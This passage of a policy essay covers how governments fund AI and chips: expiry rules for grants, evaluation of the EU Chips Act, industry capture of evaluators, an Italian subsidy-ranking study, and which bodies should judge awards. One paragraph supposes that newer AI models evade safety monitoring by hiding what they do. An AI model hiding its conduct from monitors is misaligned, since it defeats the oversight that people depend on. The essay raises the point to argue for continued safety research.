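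In July 2025 Intel canceled its planned chip plants in Magdeburg, for which Germany had set aside almost €10 billion. Germany kept the money, as it had with most of the ACC grant, because the plants had never been built, but it lost several years in which it might have backed something else. According to CMS's *State aid hot topics*, the Commission may approve aid for the entire funding gap of a new kind of chip plant if, among other conditions, the plant will be viable in the long term without continued support. That condition is sensible, but officials have to use a forecast to judge whether a plant meets it.

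In June 2026, the Commission proposed to replace the Chips Act and published the evaluation that the law required by September. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) covers the period up to November 2025 and mostly measures outputs and short-term results, because many projects were at an early stage. Its surveys drew 64 responses, 24 from national authorities and only seven from companies that use chips, although a main purpose of the law was to secure those companies' supply.

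An evaluation on a fixed date is useful, but unlike a sunset clause, it lets the program continue if the findings are inconclusive. If a successor program has already been drafted when the evaluation arrives, officials have little reason to conclude that the current one should simply end.

The Court later found similar problems in other EU funds. Agence Europe's *EU Innovation Fund does not contribute sufficiently to objectives* reports that in March 2026 the Court criticized how the Innovation Fund, which supports clean technology, had judged whether projects were ready, since some "were later cancelled or delayed". The consultancy Innovayt, citing the Court's report, puts the cancellations at 40 of the 228 projects first selected. Europa Press' *El Tribunal de Cuentas alerta de que las ayudas de la UE* (2026) reports that in October the Court warned that the EU's €17 billion in innovation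 aid hardly reaches the market. A cancellation rate of 18 percent is not alarming for risky technology, and Rodrik would worry more about a fund that never canceled anything. The important question is how much the Innovation Fund had paid each project by the time it ended.

Since the 2024 report, EU spending on AI has moved from research grants toward computing sites. The gigafactories have something close to an unplanned sunset clause, because most of their EU money depends on a budget that governments have not yet agreed. If the first sites to open are half empty, governments can decline to pay for the second phase.

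### An expiry rule for AI

Public AI funding pays for things that become outdated at very different rates, so a single end date for a whole program would be too late for some and too early for others.

| What the state pays for | How long it stays useful | What to ask at expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and power connections | Decades | Would customers outside the program pay enough to keep the site open? |
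| Chips | Roughly five years | Do people use the hours, and could the state rent equivalent hours for less? |
| A general model | Months | Does it do the ministries' work better than the best model that anyone can download? |
| A safety method | Until models change | Does it still work on models released since the award? |

The measure should move with the technology, as Korea's 95 percent target does. Suppose a state funds a national model that can do 70 of 100 agreed government tasks, when the best downloadable model can do 60, and the contract requires the national model to reach 75 within a year. A year later it can do 80, but the best downloadable model can do 85. The developer has met its target, but the state is paying for a worse model than it could get for free. A renewal rule based on the difference between the two scores would end the funding. Control might still justify some of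 the funding, but the developer would have to name a task for which a downloaded model on the state's own servers is not good enough.

Judging safety work only against last year's result could be dangerous. Suppose a monitoring tool catches 90 percent of staged incidents on 2026 models but only 50 percent on 2027 models. The team may have done badly, or the newer models may be better at hiding what they do. If the models are better at hiding, cutting the money would end the research just as the problem got worse. The ministry should therefore test the tool against other methods on the same new models. If a cheap alternative also catches 50 percent, the grant has added little. If the alternatives catch 10 percent, the case for renewal is stronger than it was a year before.

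Short terms can discourage long projects. A company will not build a data center that takes three years to finish if its support could lapse after one. The state can deal with this by guaranteeing the long-lived part of the contract and letting the rest expire. For example, it could promise to buy a set number of computing hours for five years but fund a national model for only 12 months at a time. The state should publish the rules for each renewal before the term begins, as the Commission requires for clawbacks, so that firms can decide whether to take part.

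The recipient and its sponsoring ministry should have to justify renewal, rather than the finance ministry having to prove that the money was wasted. The recipient has the information, and under this rule an unconvincing application gets no money. But a sponsor that has staked its reputation on a program will usually support it, as the Commission's record with its own frameworks suggests. The program's intended users can give more reliable evidence. If hospitals and tax offices had to cover a tenth of a national model's cost from their own budgets to keep it going, those that found it useless would decline to pay. Safety research has no such customers, so the ministry could instead ask whether independent researchers had used the published results.

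None of this will work if the state is still better off continuing than stopping. In the example of the poor project, the state paid a second 100 because finishing would bring in 150, a gain of 50, while stopping would bring in nothing. Suppose instead that the contract entitles the state to the code, data and machines if the grant ends, and that another team could finish the project for 90. The state now gains 60 by stopping the first firm, so it has no reason to give in. A firm that knows this has less reason to apply with a poor project. The state would have to secure these rights in the first contract, because the firm will not give them up once it knows that the state is thinking of ending the grant.

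## Who does the judging

Deposits, milestones and expiry dates work only if the evaluator can tell good work from bad and is willing to say so. An evaluator who understands too little, or who hopes to work for the applicant, will pass work that only looks good. If this happens often enough, no deposit can keep rent-seekers out without also driving away genuine applicants.

Ignorance and favoritism in officials do the same damage, but their remedies conflict. Officials learn about AI mostly from the people who build it, and the usual way to keep officials impartial is to keep them away from those people.

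### Embedded autonomy

In *Embedded Autonomy* (1995), the sociologist Peter Evans compared how the governments of Brazil, India and Korea tried to build computer industries in the 1970s and 1980s. Evans argued that a state needs both autonomy and embeddedness to do this well. Autonomy comes from recruiting officials on merit and giving them long careers worth protecting, so that they pursue the organization's goals instead of selling favors. Without it, a state cannot rise above the interests of the firms it talks to. Embeddedness means standing ties to firms, through which officials learn what is going on and keep renegotiating goals. A state that lacks these ties is short of information and cannot rely on private firms to carry out its plans.

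Officials can be highly autonomous and still have close ties to industry. A civil servant who expects to stay in the ministry for thirty years can visit a factory every week without wanting anything from its owner. In *The Political Economy of Industrial Policy*, Juhász and Lane (2024) write that an agency with autonomy and no ties "risks flying blind". They describe how a Korean state laboratory led the country's memory chip project while the conglomerates helped plan it and their researchers worked alongside the government's. They also cite Taiwan's Industrial Development Bureau, which withdrew protection from local makers of video recorders when they failed to become competitive.

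The idea is easy to misuse, since anyone can call an agency well balanced after it succeeds. Evans guards against this by tying autonomy to things an outsider can check in advance, such as how a ministry hires and promotes. By that standard, Korea came close to the ideal, while Brazil and India met it only partly.

Evans also found that success weakened the state's position. By the late 1980s, local computer firms in all three countries had grown strong enough to attract foreign partners such as IBM, and they then needed their governments less. A government that funds a leading AI developer today starts in this weaker position, because the developer already has foreign investors and customers.

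### How AI strains both halves

Applicants hold most of what officials need to judge them. If a developer reports that a new training method makes its model safer, it may be the only organization with the training records, the engineers who understand them and enough chips to repeat the experiment. Officials may talk to the developer every week and still be unable to check its claims. They are also less independent, because they need the developer's cooperation now and may want a job there later.

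*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with experts from government, universities and civil society about how companies influence American AI policy. The questions were about regulation, but most of the channels of influence could also affect a funding program. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Channel | Interviews that named it, out of 17 | How it could affect a funding program |
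|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | The ministry defines "safety" by tests that one applicant already passes |
| Advocacy | 13 | Applicants meet officials privately, or speak through a trade association |
| Academic capture | 10 | An applicant funds the professors who will review its proposal |
| Information management | 9 | An applicant publishes its successes and withholds its failures |
| Status | 7 | Reviewers defer to a famous engineer |
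| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles make a project look inevitable |

Agenda-setting is the most worrying of these for a funder because it happens before the evaluator starts work. An impartial panel that applies a skewed definition of safety will produce skewed results, and nothing in its scores will look wrong. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to argue about technical details, and compared this to arguing with the military about strategy using the military's own statistics.

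Academic capture weakens the case for the obvious judges, professors. University researchers often lack the computing power to study large models, so they work with the companies that have it. One interviewee recalled asking a small group of critics of corporate influence at an AI ethics conference how many had ever had ties to the AI laboratory DeepMind, and finding that a large share had.

The table counts the interviews in which each channel came up. It does not measure how often companies use a channel or whether it works. The interviewer showed the experts a list of channels, so their answers were partly prompted. The researchers did not recruit anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They mainly feared weak rules or none, and the older worry that large firms would use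 rules to keep out competitors came up in only three interviews.

### Counting capture in the news

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, tried to measure something similar from press coverage. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture and recorded 249 instances in 100 news articles. Twenty-five came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories from the months around three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI law. Two team members labeled each article separately, then settled their differences by discussion.

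Before that discussion, the two readers had chosen exactly the same labels for 21 articles, had at least one label in common for another 44, and had none in common for 35. Exact agreement is hard to reach when a reader can choose several labels from a long list, but the final count still depended heavily on the discussion.

The count also depends on where the articles came from. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the forum articles and 3 percent of the Reuters stories. Officials moving between government and industry appeared in 24 percent of the forum articles and 5 percent of the Reuters stories. Researchers interested in capture chose the forum articles. The Reuters sample is also skewed, because the team kept only stories whose headlines contained words such as "openai", "ceo" or "antitrust".

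Some of the 27 mechanisms do not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, which includes proof that the industry intended to turn policy away from the public interest. A company can break privacy law without influencing the people who wrote it. Another mechanism covers governments that repeat industry's arguments, but a news story seldom reveals whether a minister who worries about competitiveness got the idea from a company. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not measure how much capture occurs, yet they urge policymakers to treat it as an emergency, which a count of news reports cannot support.

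The study is more useful to a funder as a checklist. In four of the ten cases of officials moving between government and industry, the official still held a stake in a company while in office. A ministry can check for such stakes before it appoints a judge. The two readers' method is also worth copying. If panel members score proposals separately and the ministry keeps those first scores, it can later see whether one persuasive member swayed the others.

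### Rules and discretion

A government could try to avoid biased judges by using a formula. *Making Subsidies Work* (Cingano, Palomba and colleagues, 2025) studies an Italian program that used both a formula and political judgment. Between 1996 and 2007, the program gave firms nearly €26 billion for 77,000 investment projects, mostly in the poorer south.

Italy ranked the applicants in each region by score and funded them from the top until the money ran out. Three parts of the score were objective: how much the firm would invest for each euro it requested, how many jobs it promised, and how its request compared with an EU benchmark. From 1998 regional politicians added points of their own. They had to set these the previous October, before anyone had applied, and could assign them only by town, industry and type of investment, not to a named firm.

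Firms that scored just above the cutoff invested 43 percent more than firms just below it during the three years of the subsidy, and after six years they had 17 percent more employees. Cingano and colleagues then estimated what each new job would have cost the public if Italy had ranked applicants differently.

| Basis for ranking applicants | Public cost per new job |
|---|---|
| Objective score and politicians' points (the actual policy) | €179,000 |
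| Objective score only | €159,000 |
| Politicians' points only | €253,000 |
| Estimated cost of creating a job | €83,000 |

Allocating €1 billion by the objective score alone would have created about 6,300 jobs, compared with about 4,000 using the politicians' points alone. The politicians favored smaller firms that asked for larger subsidies, and areas with high youth unemployment. Part of the extra €94,000 per job may therefore have gone to helping struggling areas, which is a legitimate aim, but the study cannot show how much.

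The formula had weaknesses too. Firms with high objective scores were more likely than others to lose the subsidy after winning it, possibly because they had promised more than they could deliver. The cheapest ranking, at €83,000, relies on estimates of which firms create jobs at the lowest cost, and Italy could have made those estimates only by studying earlier rounds. A ministry that records the results of each round can therefore write a better formula for the next.

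An Italian result partly conflicts with the British evaluation, in which large firms took the money without expanding. In Italy, jobs cost €78,000 each at firms with at least 250 employees and €253,000 each at small firms. Small firms grew by a larger percentage but added few jobs for the money they received. The researchers excluded the largest 1 percent of firms, which employed about 5,000 people on average, so the result is weak evidence about the biggest technology companies. It is a reason not to assume that a medium-sized applicant will waste a grant.

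A formula may choose projects better than experts when the goal is easy to count, like jobs, but worse when it is not, like alignment research. Suppose a ministry must choose between two projects, one worth 100 to the public and the other 40, and does not know which is which. For jobs, a formula might pick the better project 80 percent of the time, for an average value of 88, while honest experts who pick it 70 percent of the time would average 82. For alignment research, a formula that counts papers or benchmark gains might be right only 55 percent of the time and average 73, which is less than the honest experts' 82. Experts who always favor the same applicant would be right half the time and average 70, which is less than even this formula.

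With these invented figures, a ministry that cannot tell whether its experts are biased should still prefer them to the formula unless it thinks the chance of bias is above 75 percent. If the formula were right 65 percent of the time, that threshold would fall to 25 percent. The case for expert discretion therefore depends on how inaccurate the available formula is. The Italian result compares a formula with politicians' priorities, not with the judgment of specialists who have read the proposals, so it does not settle whether experts would do better.

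A sensible division is to let experts judge the research and to set the rest of the process by rule, including who may apply, who may sit on the panel, how the scores combine and when the decision is due. Politicians can still rank purposes, such as security above language models, if they do so before they know who is applying. The panel should also publish its reasons and detailed scores, which Motif had to ask for in Korea.

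### Five possible judges

The body that does the judging has interests of its own, and each of the likely candidates is weak in a different place.

| Judge | Incentive | Access | How applicants could capture it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry | To show that its program works | Applications, contracts and regular contact with recipients | It needs recipients to succeed, and its staff may want to work for them |
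| Competition authority | To protect rivals and customers | Company documents, where the law lets it demand them | It relies on firms' forecasts, and its former staff advise firms |
| Audit court | To find waste and be right about it | Government files, usually after the money has gone | It is hard to lobby, but may depend on the ministry to explain the technology |
| Government AI testing institute | To keep its technical reputation and developers' cooperation | Models, often only with the developer's consent | Developers can threaten to withdraw access, and they recruit from the same small group of specialists |
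| Outside panel | To keep the respect of its members' peers | Whatever the ministry shows it | Applicants fund members' research or supply their computing |

Ministries now do much of the judging. Juhász and Lane found that even in the large economies that hire civil servants mostly on merit, about half of the agencies running industrial policy lack independence from politicians. A minister who announced a national AI model has reason to avoid declaring it a failure, although Korea's ministry has cut individual teams.

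A competition authority is better at judging whether a firm would have gone ahead without the aid, since it is used to reading board papers, but it has no particular knowledge of whether a safeguard works. Audit courts are the most independent, but their findings come latest. The European Court of Auditors criticized the EU's vague AI investment targets six years after the Commission had set them.

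Only a testing institute can examine the system itself, so the position of the British and American institutes matters. The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In June that year, the US Commerce Department turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and added the task of guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. That task will make it awkward for the center to report that an American product is unsafe.

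Both institutes test models by agreement with the developers. Congress has not made outside testing compulsory, and Birhane and colleagues report that Britain has delayed its AI bill. An institute that needs developers' consent has reason to word a bad result gently, since a developer that feels mistreated can refuse the next test. The British institute also belongs to the department that promotes the country's technology industry. When the institute started a fund for alignment research in 2025, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business were among the backers. That money probably supports useful work, but it also means that companies whose models the institute tests help pay for one of its programs.

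Public funding can correct part of this imbalance. A grant contract can require the recipient to let the institute test its system and publish the result. A developer that withdraws access then loses the money, and the institute needs no new law. The contract gives the institute no power over developers that never ask for public money, but in their case there is no award to judge.

No single body can answer every question, so a ministry could divide the work. The institute would test the systems, the competition authority would examine whether the aid is necessary, and the panel would assess the research. The audit court would later check whether they followed the rules. Dividing the work risks leaving nobody responsible. Thailand in the 1970s had many development agencies with overlapping duties, and Juhász and Lane describe how this duplication gave politicians more opportunities for patronage.

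According to *Building on a swamp* (2026), Korea's car industry and Taiwan's chip industry each had one leading agency, protected from rent-seeking interference but accountable to the executive, other agencies and the private sector. *Normalizing Industrial Policy* (Rodrik, 2008) also lists accountability as one of three things industrial policy needs, along with embeddedness and "carrots-and-sticks". An AI fund could give one agency the final decision and require it to explain in writing whenever it overrules another body.

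### Knowing enough to refuse

People who work with AI companies often reply that strict independence would leave officials ignorant. They are right if independence means isolation, and Evans would agree. An official barred from talking to developers will fund projects that were out of date before the call opened. Long bans on working for industry also reduce the number of people willing to become officials, which is a serious problem in a field with few specialists. Wei and colleagues accept that governments have to balance such limits against their need for technical talent.

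But officials can learn from sources other than the applicant. Korea's planners had a state laboratory that could do some of the chip research itself, so they did not depend entirely on what the conglomerates told them. One person interviewed by Wei and colleagues proposed public AI infrastructure as a way to reduce capture. A testing institute with its own chips, for example, could repeat a developer's experiment instead of reading a report about it. If this capacity cost €20 million in a €1 billion program and raised the share of money going to good projects from 60 to 65 percent, it would redirect €50 million and be worth the cost.

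Officials can also arrange their contact with firms so that they learn more from them and become less indebted to them. One group of staff can visit companies while another chooses which ones get funding, and a public record of meetings would let outsiders see who had been advising whom. Since 2015, Peru has run regular working groups in which officials and firms from one industry identify obstacles and try to remove them. The groups spend little public money, which probably makes the firms more candid, since a company that wants a permit has less reason to exaggerate than one that wants a grant.

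Officials can sometimes make up for missing information by changing the terms of funding. ADEME, the French agency for the ecological transition, initially paid flat subsidies, but noticed that some projects were earning windfall profits. It switched to advances that firms repay if they succeed, which work much like the royalties that Israel's innovation agency collects. On an advance of 50, a firm with a 90 percent chance of success can expect to keep 5, while one with a 30 percent chance can expect to keep 35. Most of the help therefore goes to the riskier project, even though the agency does not know which one that is. To make this change, ADEME needed enough contact with its recipients to notice the windfalls and enough independence from them to remove the windfalls.

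Evans thought that close ties to industry alone shut out everyone else. Drawing on Austria and the Indian state of Kerala, he suggested that states might do better with ties to other groups as well, such as organized labor. For an AI fund, these could include hospitals that would use a system, researchers who have tried to break it, and the applicant's competitors. These groups have interests too, and a competitor may exaggerate faults as readily as the applicant hides them. But when they disagree about a fact, officials at least know which fact to check.

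In a small country, almost everyone able to judge an application may have worked for one of the applicants. Foreign evaluators have fewer such ties, and Korea's ministry had one, Artificial Analysis, test the four models. But a ministry may be unwilling to show a foreign evaluator the defenses of a military system, and may then have to use a domestic expert with a known connection to an applicant. If so, it should publish the connection and have a second expert, with ties to a different company, score the same work separately.
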